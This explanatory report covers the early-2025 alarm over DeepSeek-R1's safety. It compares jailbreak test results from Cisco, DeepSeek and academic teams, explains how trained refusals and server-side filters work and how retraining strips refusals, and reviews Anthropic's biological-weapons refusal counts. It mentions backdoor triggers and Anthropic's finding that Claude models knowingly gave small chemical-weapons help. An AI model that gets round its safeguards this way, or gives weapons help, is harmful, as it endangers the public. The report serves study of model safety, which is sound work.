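# The DeepSeek-R1 safety alarm of 2025 and what followed

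## What DeepSeek-R1 is and what was claimed about it in early 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. It is also a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, had offered the best-known reasoning model, o1, since September 2024, but only as a service on its own computers. DeepSeek published R1's weights, the billions of numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Anyone with enough hardware could therefore run, alter and share it. Within four weeks, security researchers, a rival developer and several governments had warned that it was unsafe. They did not all mean the same thing by "unsafe", and some were referring to DeepSeek's app rather than the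 model.

### What DeepSeek released

In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) claimed that R1 performed on par with OpenAI's o1. It released the code and weights under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell them. It also sold developers access to the model at $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). OpenAI charged $60 per million for o1, according to Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*.

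Few people could run the full model at home. DeepSeek built R1 on the base version of its earlier model V3, which has 671 billion parameters, or weights, though it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. The model is too large for a consumer laptop, as Meyer (2025) pointed out in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*. So DeepSeek also released six smaller models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one. According to the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), it took existing open models, Qwen from the Chinese company Alibaba and Llama from the American company Meta, and trained them further on 800,000 samples generated with R1. A person who "ran DeepSeek on a laptop" that January was almost certainly running a Qwen or Llama model that had learned R1's way of working through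 a problem.

DeepSeek's app came out on 10 January, ten days before R1, and Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025) described it as powered by V3. Users could access R1 by turning on a "Deep Thinking" mode, according to the press release translated in Geopolitechs' *DeepSeek Launches Next-Generation Model on Par with OpenAI-o1 Official Version*. By 27 January the app was the top free app in Apple's US store.

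A headline about "DeepSeek" that week could therefore refer to V3 in the app, R1 in the app, R1 through the developers' channel, the full downloaded weights or a small Qwen derivative. These differ in their safeguards, the measures that make a model or service decline harmful requests, so a finding about one may not apply to another.

### How a model learns to refuse, and what a filter does

After its initial training, a language model has not yet been trained to refuse requests. It predicts the next token, and the most likely continuation of a question about explosives may well be an answer. Developers then teach it to refuse, first by showing it example conversations in which the assistant declines, and then through reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a prompt, a scoring rule rates them, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers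 more likely.

What gets scored is what the model learns. DeepSeek first trained a forerunner, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with points for correct answers to mathematics, coding and logic problems and for putting the reasoning in the right format. Nothing in that reward concerned harm. For R1 itself the company added a safety reward model, a second model whose only job is to score answers, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses that carried the label "safe" or "unsafe". It scored the whole response, reasoning included, whereas the score for helpfulness covered only the final summary. These scores came in late. The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps, and Guo and colleagues brought in the general instructions and preference scores only for the final 400, because longer training against a scoring model risks teaching the model to game the scorer. (The safety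 part of the paper uses data from April 2025, so the people who raised the alarm in January could not have read it.)

This training gives the model a tendency to refuse harmful requests, which is stored in the weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too. A jailbreak, an input built to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, can get around this tendency, and further training can erode it. DeepSeek acknowledges both limits in its paper. The small models learned from R1's written output without reinforcement learning, so DeepSeek never trained them against the safety reward model. Any refusals they make must come from Qwen's or Llama's original training and from the examples R1 supplied.

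Guo and colleagues describe a filter, a separate program between the model and the user, for DeepSeek's "official" services. They don't specify whether it covers the app, the website or the developers' channel, all of which DeepSeek runs on its own servers. After each exchange, the filter checks the user's question against a list of keywords. If one matches, it sends the question and answer to V3 with eleven written standards, and withdraws the answer if V3 judges that it breaks any of them. The standards forbid help with making weapons and drugs. They also require compliance with "local policies, laws, and regulations", so the filter can enforce both public safety and Chinese censorship.

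Meyer saw what looks like this kind of filter. When asked about Tiananmen Square, the app began to type an account of the 1989 massacre, then replaced it with a stock apology. The model's weights had produced the answer, and something outside them removed it. Ablove and colleagues, from the University of Michigan and the University of California at Berkeley, studied such blocking in March 2025 by intercepting the traffic between their browser and five Chinese chatbots. DeepSeek's website, then running V3, blocked content when the question arrived, when the answer came out and when the service searched the web. The researchers argue that Chinese providers need external blocking because the law holds them to strict content rules and trained refusals are too unreliable to meet those rules.

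A company can tighten its filter quickly without changing the model. But the filter runs on the company's servers, so people who download R1 don't get it. DeepSeek therefore recommends that developers who offer R1 build a similar one.

### One request, three routes

Suppose a man wants step-by-step instructions for making an explosive from household goods, and puts the question to R1.

Someone who uses the DeepSeek app has an account tied to an email address or telephone number, and their questions go to servers in China. The model may refuse to answer, and if it doesn't, a filter may remove the answer. DeepSeek has the questions and the chat history. Under the privacy policy it updated on 14 February, DeepSeek (2025) may use what people type to train its models, pass it to service providers and companies in its group, and share it with law enforcement and public authorities where it believes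 in good faith that this is necessary.

He might instead use the API (application programming interface), through which other people's software sends text to R1 on DeepSeek's servers and gets text back. The trained refusals are the same, but the filter is less certain. *Create Chat Completion*, a page in DeepSeek's documentation, lists a content filter among the reasons an answer may stop short. That page predates R1, so it shows that the API had some filter, but not whether the filter ran on R1 in January or matched the one in the app. DeepSeek still receives the question. If the man is using somebody else's app built on the API, that developer can see the question too, and the man may not know that DeepSeek is involved. DeepSeek's privacy policy does not cover him, and the company leaves it to the developer to tell him what happens to his data.

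When someone runs DeepSeek-R1 on a private computer, its trained refusals are the only safeguard left. The user can reword a question repeatedly, try published jailbreaks, or retrain the model on examples in which it complies, and no company will close their account because they don't have one. Their questions never leave the machine, which helps a hospital keep patient records out of China and equally helps someone who wants to hide what they are asking.

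In a common intermediate arrangement, another company runs the downloaded weights on its own servers and sells access. That company chooses the filters and sees the data, which DeepSeek does not see.

### From release to mid-February

- 10 January 2025: DeepSeek releases its app, running V3.
- 20 January: DeepSeek releases R1, its weights and the six distilled models, and opens R1 to users of the website, the app and the API.
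- 27 January: The app overtakes ChatGPT as the top free app in Apple's US store, and markets fall as investors take fright at a cheap Chinese rival. Reports of deleted answers about Tiananmen and Xinjiang spread on the same day.
- 30 January: Italy's data protection authority orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, the first of several national restrictions.
- 31 January: The network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania publish their jailbreak test of R1.
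- Early February: Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, criticises R1's answers about biological weapons, and Australia bars DeepSeek from government devices.
- 14 February: DeepSeek revises its privacy policy.
- 15 February: South Korea suspends new downloads of the app.

### The six claims

Press coverage in those weeks mixed the warnings about DeepSeek-R1 together, but they contained six separate claims, each of which needs a different kind of test.

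1. R1 refuses almost nothing. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania made this claim, on the ground that R1 had failed to block a single one of 50 harmful prompts, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts*. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which the tester obtained a compliant answer. The claim can concern the weights or the hosted service, and a tester has to specify which, because a filter can hide weak training.

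2. R1 gives weapons-relevant answers. Amodei made this claim about biological weapons, and he runs a competitor. It concerns the weights first of all, since a filter could stop such answers in the app and could do nothing about a downloaded copy. Testing it takes more than counting refusals: somebody who knows the subject has to judge whether the answer is correct and hard to find elsewhere.

3. R1 spreads propaganda. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* collected examples from users in which DeepSeek dodged questions, deleted its own answers or gave a reply in line with the Communist Party's position, and in one of them the user was running a local copy. The claim covers both weights and service. *R1dacted*, a study of R1's censorship from May 2025, likewise places the political refusals in the downloadable model as well as in the online chatbot. Silence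 about Tiananmen and a false statement about it are different faults, though, and a test should count them separately.

4. R1 may contain backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that appears only when a certain trigger is present: a coding assistant, say, that writes sound programs until it meets a particular word and then slips in a security hole. No single report launched this claim. Security specialists and commentators raised it as a possibility that nobody could exclude, because nobody can read off from billions of numbers what a model will do in every case. It concerns the weights, and it matters most to the people who downloaded R1 precisely in order to be safe from DeepSeek. In ordinary software a "backdoor" can also mean a secret channel through which data leaks out. In DeepSeek's app that would be a matter for the fifth claim.

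5. DeepSeek sends data to China. Privacy regulators, lawyers and journalists made this claim, among them the American law firm Ropes & Gray, whose client note *DeepSeek* (2025) warned companies that the service stored all personal data on servers in China and that DeepSeek could share it with advertising and analytics partners. It concerns only the hosted service. A file of weights is a long list of numbers and opens no connection to anywhere.

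6. R1's release will lead to serious misuse. This was more often an assumption behind the alarm than a claim anyone spelled out. Amodei came near it when he placed the danger in coming models more than in the R1 of that month. It bears on both the weights and the service, but more heavily on the weights: DeepSeek can ban a customer, and it cannot recall a download.

The first four claims are about the model, so anyone with the weights can test them and publish the prompts for others to repeat the tests. A clean result on the fourth would prove little, though, because the tester may not have found the trigger. The fifth is about the company's conduct, and the evidence for it lies in policies, network traffic and what regulators can get DeepSeek to disclose. The sixth is a prediction that no laboratory test can settle.

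Several of the other claims imply a prediction. "R1 gives weapons-relevant answers" alarms people because they assume that the answer is right, that it tells the reader something he could not have found otherwise, that the reader means harm, and that he has the materials and skill to act on it. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. The second concerns marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other models, and a test that only counts refusals does not measure it. Similarly, evidence that R1 repeats a party line does not show that anyone believes it, and evidence that chats are stored on a server in Hangzhou or Beijing does not show that an official has read them.

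Waiting to see what happens won't settle the sixth claim either, because a year without reported misuse would be weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Misuse through the app or the API leaves records with DeepSeek, but DeepSeek has to choose to review them and publish what it finds. Misuse of a private copy leaves no record with anyone, and is discovered only if the culprit is caught with the model on their computer or their work shows traces of it.

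## The jailbreak tests and what their scores measure

The claim that R1 refuses almost nothing rests mainly on a test that Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania published on 31 January 2025. Cisco's researchers came from Robust Intelligence, a security company that Cisco had bought the year before, according to SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test*. The test cost less than 50 dollars and produced the most quoted result of the alarm, that R1 complied with all 50 harmful requests. Other researchers, and eventually DeepSeek, ran larger tests and reported rates from 4% to about 95%. Most of that spread comes from which requests the testers sent, whether they used a jailbreak, and whether a filter stood between the model and the user.

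### How Cisco ran the test

The requests came from *HarmBench*, a public benchmark. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) wrote its 400 text requests by hand, after summarising the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. They ask for things that most people would not want a public chatbot to do. Half are self-contained requests, a quarter ask for copyrighted text, and a quarter come with a background passage that the model has to use. They fall into seven subject categories, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. Cisco drew 50 of the 400 at random, and its sample covered six of the seven categories.

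For each request, Cisco then ran a program that searched automatically for a jailbreak, an input that would make the target model comply. The attack success rate was the share of requests for which it found one. HarmBench supplied plain harmful requests, and Cisco's program turned them into jailbreaks, a distinction missing from Dyos's description of the material as 50 common "jailbreak" prompts. The 100% rate therefore does not show how often R1 would have refused the unaltered requests, and Cisco published no such baseline.

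The team set every model's temperature to 0. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely one. At 0 it always picks the likeliest, so the same input gives the same answer and other people can repeat the test. Roughly, a model that would otherwise refuse a request 60% of the time will always refuse it at temperature 0, and one that would refuse it 40% of the time never will. The setting therefore doesn't hold models to their safeguards as strictly as possible, although ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* described it that way.

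Software then checked each reply for a refusal, and people verified the jailbreaks. Cisco promised details of the attack program in a later post. In the first post, it did not say whether it had run the downloaded weights or used a hosted service, so readers cannot tell whether a filter was running.

### Fifty prompts and the margin of error

The researchers ran the same attack on five American models. News reports disagree about its success rate against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which ITPro printed as 26% and the telecoms trade magazine Capacity as 36%. Cisco's chart shows 36%, which fits SecurityWeek's statement that every model other than R1 and o1 fell between 36% and 96%. All the rates correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 50, so readers can calculate the statistical uncertainty of each.

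| Model (developer) | Successful attacks out of 50 | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 | 86% | 73–94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 | 64% | 49–77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

The 95% interval for R1's compliance rate under this attack runs from 93% to 100%. By the usual convention, such an interval excludes any rate that would produce the observed result less than 2.5% of the time. If R1 would comply with a fraction p of all the requests HarmBench might supply, the chance of 50 successes in 50 independent draws is p^50. A model that resists one attack in 25 (p = 0.96) would therefore still comply with all 50 requests 13% of the time. At p = 0.90, the chance is about 0.5%. It falls to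 2.5% when p is about 0.93, which sets the lower end of the interval.

Llama's interval overlaps most of R1's, but two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so it is better to compare the models directly. R1 and Llama together faced 100 attacks and resisted 2, and Llama accounted for both. If the two models were equally weak, both resistances would come from the same model about half the time (49 cases in 99). Cisco's data therefore don't distinguish R1 from Llama, the weakest American model in the test. They do distinguish R1 from GPT-4o, which resisted seven attacks. If those two models were equally weak, all seven resistances would come from the same model only about once in 80 tries. The data separate R1 from the other three models by a wide margin.

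Llama was also the only other model in the table with downloadable weights, and these two open-weight models were the weakest. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic ran the other four as services, so any filters they used would have improved those models' results.

Results for single subjects are much less certain than the overall rates. ITPro reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did well on other subjects, complied with 87.5% of the cybercrime requests. That figure most likely represents seven prompts out of eight, which gives a confidence interval from 47% to nearly 100%. All these intervals account only for the random selection of prompts from HarmBench. A stronger attack program or a different judge could change every figure in the table.

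### What the rate leaves out

Mazeika and colleagues define the attack success rate for a harmful behaviour y as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(x_i), y),

where x_1 to x_N are the inputs the attacker builds, f(x_i) is the model's reply to one of them, and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it didn't. Cisco used a variant that counts requests: a request scores 1 if the program found any jailbreak that worked. Cisco's rate therefore depends on how long the program keeps trying, and it describes what a persistent attacker can get, which is more than an ordinary user would stumble on.

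The classifier doesn't rate the quality of a response. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model "clearly tried" to do what it should have refused, so a request for malicious software scores 1 even if the code doesn't run. They chose this rule to separate the strength of a model's safeguards from its competence, because otherwise a model too weak to write the software would look safe. That is sensible for a study of refusals, but judging how dangerous R1 is also requires knowing how competent it is. DeepSeek acknowledges in *DeepSeek-R1* that stronger reasoning lets a jailbroken R1 give more workable harmful plans.

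The attack success rate also doesn't measure marginal risk. Mazeika and colleagues ran a small check of this. One of them drew 20 requests at random from each of three sources and searched Google for the answers, with a ten-minute limit. The searches satisfied 55% of the requests from an older dataset called MaliciousInstruct, 50% of those from another called AdvBench, and none of the HarmBench requests that come with background material. The other half of HarmBench consists of self-contained requests like those in AdvBench. A successful attack using one of these may well produce something a search engine would have found, while a successful attack using a request with background material probably would not. Cisco broke down its results by subject, without separating these two kinds of request.

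Mazeika and colleagues also warn against comparing rates from different papers. Under older scoring methods, the rate could shift by up to 30% depending on how long an answer the tester allowed, and they call comparisons across papers that used those methods "effectively meaningless". Cisco avoided this problem by testing six models with the same attack, but its 100% can't be reliably compared with another team's 12%.

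### Tests by other outsiders

Enkrypt AI, which sells safeguards for AI systems, published its own comparison of R1 and o1 in the Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek-R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* (2025). It claimed that R1 was 11 times as likely as o1 to produce harmful output and that 45% of its harmful-content tests got past R1's safeguards. If the two figures describe the same test, o1 failed about 4% of the time. Enkrypt AI also reported that 83% of its bias tests and 78% of its cybersecurity tests succeeded against R1, that 6.68% of R1's responses contained toxic language, and that R1 had explained how a chemical warfare agent acts on DNA.

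The summary doesn't give the number of prompts, so nobody can calculate a confidence interval for the 11-fold figure. A multiple also depends heavily on the comparison model. By Cisco's figures, R1 was 3.8 times as likely as o1-preview to comply, and Llama was 3.7 times as likely. Enkrypt AI compared R1 with Claude 3 Opus on bias, with GPT-4o on toxic language, and with o1 on harmful content and insecure code. Because the comparison model changes, the list doesn't show whether R1 did worse than all of them on everything, though it may well have.

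Two academic groups published their methods in more detail. In *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1*, Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues (2025), from Mondragon University and the University of Seville, put 1,260 unsafe requests to each model. Their tool generated three requests for every combination of 14 subjects, six writing styles and five kinds of persuasion. OpenAI had given them early access to o3-mini, a small reasoning model, under its safety testing programme. DeepSeek-R1 gave 151 unsafe answers (11.98%) and o3-mini gave 15 (1.19%).

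The tenfold gap comes with two qualifications. Arrieta and colleagues could not fit the full R1 on their hardware, so they tested the 70-billion-parameter version, a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They also tested o3-mini through OpenAI's API, which rejected 565 of the 1,260 requests for violating its policies before the model could answer. They counted those rejections as safe and acknowledged that they had compared OpenAI's whole system with a bare model. Among the 695 requests that reached o3-mini, 2.2% got unsafe responses, still less than a fifth of the DeepSeek model's rate, though the filter had presumably removed the worst requests.

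The judging had weak points too. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, sorted the answers, and the researchers then reread all those it had marked unsafe or uncertain but none it had marked safe, so both rates may be too low. They also noted that a different team might have judged differently, for example on answers about civilians using firearms, which many Europeans regard with more suspicion than people elsewhere.

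A Chinese group based mainly at Beihang University and the AI laboratory of 360, a security company, tested the full R1 in *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). They wrote 3,100 test cases in Chinese and English, based on a Chinese standard for the security of generative AI services, and ran them on R1 and on V3, which shares its base model. The standard's first category, violations of "core socialist values", covers both promoting terrorism and subverting the regime, so an answer can count as unsafe because it offends the Chinese state.

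On plain requests in Chinese, R1 gave unsafe answers in 14.8% to 28.0% of cases, depending on the category. In English the range was 54.3% to 69.0%. V3 stayed between 4.5% and 21.1% in both languages. Ying and colleagues report an average gap of 21.7 percentage points between English and Chinese, but nearly all of it comes from R1, whose rate was about 40 points higher in English, while V3's was fewer than 4 points higher. On these figures, someone who typed a harmful request into R1 in January 2025, with no jailbreak and no filter, would have got an unsafe answer more than half the time in English and about a quarter of the time in Chinese.

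The order reversed under jailbreaks. The group combined its requests with typical published jailbreak methods, and people checked all the answers that R1 and V3 gave. V3's rate reached 95% to 100% in many categories, while R1's was mostly 80% to 90% in Chinese and 85% to 95% in English. R1's rates are close to those Cisco found independently with different requests and a different attack. So R1 was no weaker under attack than V3, the older DeepSeek model, which had attracted little alarm.

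Cisco, Enkrypt AI and 360 all sell security products, so they have reason to publish alarming results and leave dull ones unpublished. Cisco described its method as similar to the one behind its AI Defense product, and concluded that companies should buy safeguards from third parties. The most useful check on these companies' results comes from DeepSeek, which has the opposite incentive.

### DeepSeek's own evaluation

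DeepSeek did not immediately respond when Dyos asked for comment. It answered in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, R1 is thought to be the first major large language model to go through peer review, and DeepSeek clarified details about the model's safety in response to the reviewers. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* contains a long safety report.

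DeepSeek's staff wrote 20 Chinese questions for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, making 1,120 questions across the two languages. A version of GPT-4o labeled every reply as unsafe, safe, or a refusal, where "safe" meant that the model gave a relevant answer and warned about the risks. In a sample, its labels matched human ones more than 95% of the time. For the jailbreak test, DeepSeek combined the same questions with randomly chosen items from a collection of 2,232 jailbreak templates in the style of published ones. It ran R1 and V3 with and without the filter from its official services.

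| System | Unsafe, plain question | Refused, plain question | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 alone | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
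| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

Used alone, R1 refused only 5.6% of plain questions, so the claim that it refuses almost nothing is close to true. But 69% of its replies were answers that the judge rated safe, so the claim is less damning than it sounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused even less often and gave far fewer unsafe answers. A tester who counted only refusals would rank the two models as similarly lax.

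In DeepSeek's own tests, jailbreaks raised R1's share of unsafe responses from 25.2% to 85.9%, more than twice that of any other system in the table, and cut its refusals to 1.9%. DeepSeek describes R1's inherent safety as "moderate" and comparable to GPT-4o's. That holds for plain questions, where the two are three points apart, but with jailbreaks the gap is 55 points. CAISI, the US government's testing body, later found a similar gap between an updated R1 and American models, 94% against 8%. DeepSeek's published results confirm Cisco's central point that R1's trained refusals give way to jailbreaks.

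With the filter, the share of R1's responses to jailbreaks that were unsafe fell to 4.3%, lower than o1's. But DeepSeek wrote the keyword list, the review instructions and the test questions, and its jailbreak templates were fixed in advance. An attacker who adapts to the filter might get unsafe responses more than 4.3% of the time, which DeepSeek did not test. Mazeika and colleagues warn that filters alone can fail once a user has got the model to cooperate, and recommend combining them with trained refusals. The filter also has a drawback in ordinary use, since it raised the refusal rate on plain questions from 5.6% to 27.3%.

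The figures for the closed models include whatever filters their makers run, as DeepSeek points out. The fair comparison for DeepSeek's app is therefore R1 with its filter, which is about as safe as its American rivals if the filter works as described. For a downloaded copy, the fair comparison is R1 alone, which is the weakest system in the table.

DeepSeek also ran six public benchmarks. On five of them, R1 scored between 94.8 and 97.5 out of 100 for safety, in line with other models. On the sixth, HarmBench, the source of Cisco's requests, R1 scored 35.0 without the filter and 89.3 with it. The lower score means that about 65% of R1's replies were unsafe, and DeepSeek doesn't mention using a jailbreak. DeepSeek attributes the low score to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics. The objection is fair, since reproducing lyrics doesn't endanger anybody, but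 copyright accounts for only a quarter of HarmBench's text requests. Assuming DeepSeek used the full text set, R1 must have failed more than half of the other requests even if it failed every copyright request.

DeepSeek also translated its test questions into 50 languages, for a total of 9,330 questions, and gave 5 points for a safe answer, 4 for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. Without the filter, R1 scored 74.2% of the possible points and GPT-4o scored 75.2%. With the filter, R1 scored 85.9%, compared with 88.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. R1 scored above 60% in every language even without the filter, and DeepSeek concluded that it had no obvious weakness in any language. That conclusion fits poorly with the 40-point gap between English and Chinese that Ying and colleagues found, although the two teams used different questions and scoring methods.

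### Did cheap training or reasoning training weaken the refusals?

DeepSeek had reportedly trained R1 for about 6 million dollars, and Cisco suggested that the cheap methods, "including reinforcement learning, chain-of-thought self-evaluation, and distillation", may have compromised the model's safety mechanisms. Chain of thought is the written reasoning that comes before the answer. DJ Sampath, a Cisco vice president, put it more mildly to Wired, in a remark reprinted in TweakTown's *DeepSeek AI found to be stunningly vulnerable to jailbreaking*. He said there was a trade-off and that DeepSeek had perhaps not invested in safety. ITPro pointed out that no direct evidence linked the training methods to Cisco's test result.

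Distillation cannot have weakened R1, because DeepSeek used it to make the six small models from R1's output. Cost alone doesn't explain much either. Llama 3.1 405B was an expensive model from one of the world's richest companies, and it resisted only two of 50 attacks. Mazeika and colleagues tested 33 models and defences in 2024 and found that robustness to attack varied a great deal between model families but hardly at all with size within a family. They concluded that a developer's training data and methods matter far more than scale.

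The suspicion about reasoning training has better support, because R1 and V3 share the base model V3-Base and differ in how DeepSeek trained it afterwards. By DeepSeek's figures, R1 gave unsafe answers to 25.2% of plain questions, against 17.6% for V3, and to 85.9% under jailbreaks, against 36.4%. Ying and colleagues found R1 worse on plain requests by 31 points on average, and also found that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, was the worst of five other Chinese models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's written reasoning, reports some evidence that R1 is substantially less safe than V3 and raises the question of how reasoning training affects safety.

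Ying and colleagues suggest that the danger lies in R1's displayed reasoning. A model can set out harmful material while it considers a request and then decline in its final answer, and a judge who reads both will mark the reply unsafe. DeepSeek's HarmBench results allow a rough estimate of this effect. Without the filter, V3 scored 67.0 for safety and R1 scored 35.0. When DeepSeek hid the reasoning from the judge, R1's score rose to 58.0, so the reasoning accounted for 23 of the 32 points between the two models. The reasoning is still harmful, since anyone who runs R1 can read it. But the scores suggest that R1's final answers were not much worse than V3's on this benchmark, and that a developer could remove most of the gap by not displaying the reasoning.

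There is also evidence against the idea that reasoning weakens refusals in general. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had the lowest attack success rate in Cisco's test and the lowest unsafe share under jailbreaks of any rival in DeepSeek's, though it had the advantage of running behind OpenAI's own controls. In a later test of 15 closed models, Cisco found that the success rate of attacks spread over several messages was 44.83 points lower for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast when reasoning was switched on and everything else in the evaluation stayed the same. Reasoning seems to have helped that model resist. In the tests by Ying and colleagues, jailbreaks succeeded more often against V3, the model without reasoning training, than against R1, which is the opposite of what DeepSeek found. Ying and colleagues nonetheless write that exposed reasoning raises the risk "even under jailbreak attacks", which their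 own results for R1 and V3 don't support.

A simpler explanation for most of these results is that DeepSeek gave R1 little safety training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* calls the model's harmful answers unsurprising for that reason. DeepSeek reported using safety scores only in the last 400 steps of the final training stage. SecurityWeek noted that several security firms had got past R1's safeguards with publicly known jailbreaks that other developers had already dealt with in their own models. Fixing known jailbreaks takes staff and time, and it has no connection with whether a model reasons.

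None of these studies can fully separate the two explanations, because R1 and V3 differ in both safety training and reasoning training. To settle the matter, a developer would have to give two copies of one base model the same safety training, add reasoning training to only one, and test both. Until someone does that, Sampath's remark about investment is better supported than his company's remark about methods.

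### Refusals that anyone can train away

Whatever caused R1's weak refusals, stronger ones would have protected a downloaded copy only up to a point. Refusals sit in the same weights as the model's knowledge, and retraining on examples of compliance can remove them while leaving nearly all the knowledge in place. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2025) reported that R1's safeguards are easy to remove, as are those of other open-weight models and of closed models that customers can fine-tune, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku. In Cisco's table, R1's 100% and Llama's 96% describe the models as released, which is what a hobbyist or a company hosting an unaltered copy will get. The four-point difference doesn't matter to somebody willing to retrain a model, and even a score of 26% for R1 would have mattered little. The 26% for o1-preview applies to everyone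 who uses that model, because OpenAI keeps the weights, and OpenAI can improve it for all of them at once. Where a company sells fine-tuning, a customer can remove a closed model's refusals too, but has to send the training examples to the company, which can inspect them and close the account.

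## Answers about biological and chemical weapons

Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic makes the Claude models, claimed that R1 gives weapons-relevant answers. Figures that Anthropic released later in 2025 only partly support this claim. R1 answered dangerous questions far more often than Claude did, but it scored much lower on most of Anthropic's tests of biology knowledge.

### What Amodei said

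*Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition* (Schneider, 2025) is a podcast interview of 5 February 2025, introduced as a conversation about export controls and the race with China. Near the end, Schneider asked Amodei whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei replied that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" because it had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever" against producing such information.

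By "the worst", Amodei was referring to the model's blocks, not to how much it could help someone make a bioweapon. He said he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous" in this way, but that they were improving exponentially and might be dangerous later that year or the next. He advised DeepSeek to take the risk seriously before then, and said he would be happy for it to copy Anthropic's safety methods.

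He didn't give the number of questions, the refusal rate or any results for other models. He also didn't say which DeepSeek model Anthropic had tested, or whether it had run the weights itself or used the hosted service, where a filter might have affected the answers. For four months, outsiders had little evidence beyond his statement.

A month after the interview, Anthropic (2025) sent the White House a letter in response to its request for proposals for an AI plan. Anthropic named R1 and softened the claim, saying that the model had answered "most" questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear, but that DeepSeek did "not demonstrate direct national security-relevant capabilities". Anthropic was more worried about the capabilities of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, and reported "concerning improvements" in its ability to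 support parts of biological weapons development.

### The figures Anthropic gave Congress

In June, Anthropic's head of policy, Jack Clark, testified before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In an addendum to his statement, Clark (2025), in *Testimony of Jack Clark*, reported that Anthropic had put 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization to R1-0528, DeepSeek's updated version of R1. Experts had rated all the questions as concerning. Clark repeated the counts in written answers to the committee dated 10 September. In those answers, Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, wrote that the R1 models had no capabilities "that would create materially new national security risks", although they "frequently complied" with harmful requests.

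| Model | Refused | Not refused | Refusal rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 | 20 | 17% | 5–37% |
| One Claude 4 model | 13 | 11 | 54% | 33–74% |
| The other Claude 4 model | 12 | 12 | 50% | 29–71% |

The gap is probably real despite the small number of questions. If R1-0528 and the stricter Claude model were equally likely to refuse, a difference this large would occur about once in 70 tries. For the other Claude model, it would occur about once in 33. But R1-0528 failed to refuse 20 of the 24 questions in the table, less than twice as many as the two Claude models, which failed to refuse 11 and 12.

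Claude's results don't match what the committee took away from the hearing. Representative Haley Stevens wrote in her question to Clark that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". His answer gave the counts but didn't correct her. His original statement mentioned an "expected 50% refusal threshold" for such content, which one Claude model met exactly and the other exceeded by one question. Clark doesn't explain where the threshold comes from. It may be so far below 100% because vaccine researchers ask some of the same questions as weapons makers, and a model that refused them all couldn't help the researchers.

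Clark reports malicious wording as a separate finding and doesn't say that the 24 questions were phrased that way. He also doesn't say whether the Claude models ran with the extra filters that Anthropic places around its products. If they did, the comparison is between a model with added filters and one without, as in several of the jailbreak tests.

Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also knowingly gave small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in some tests where the models operated a computer. Anthropic published that finding itself and judged the overall risk low but not negligible.

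### The charge of self-interest

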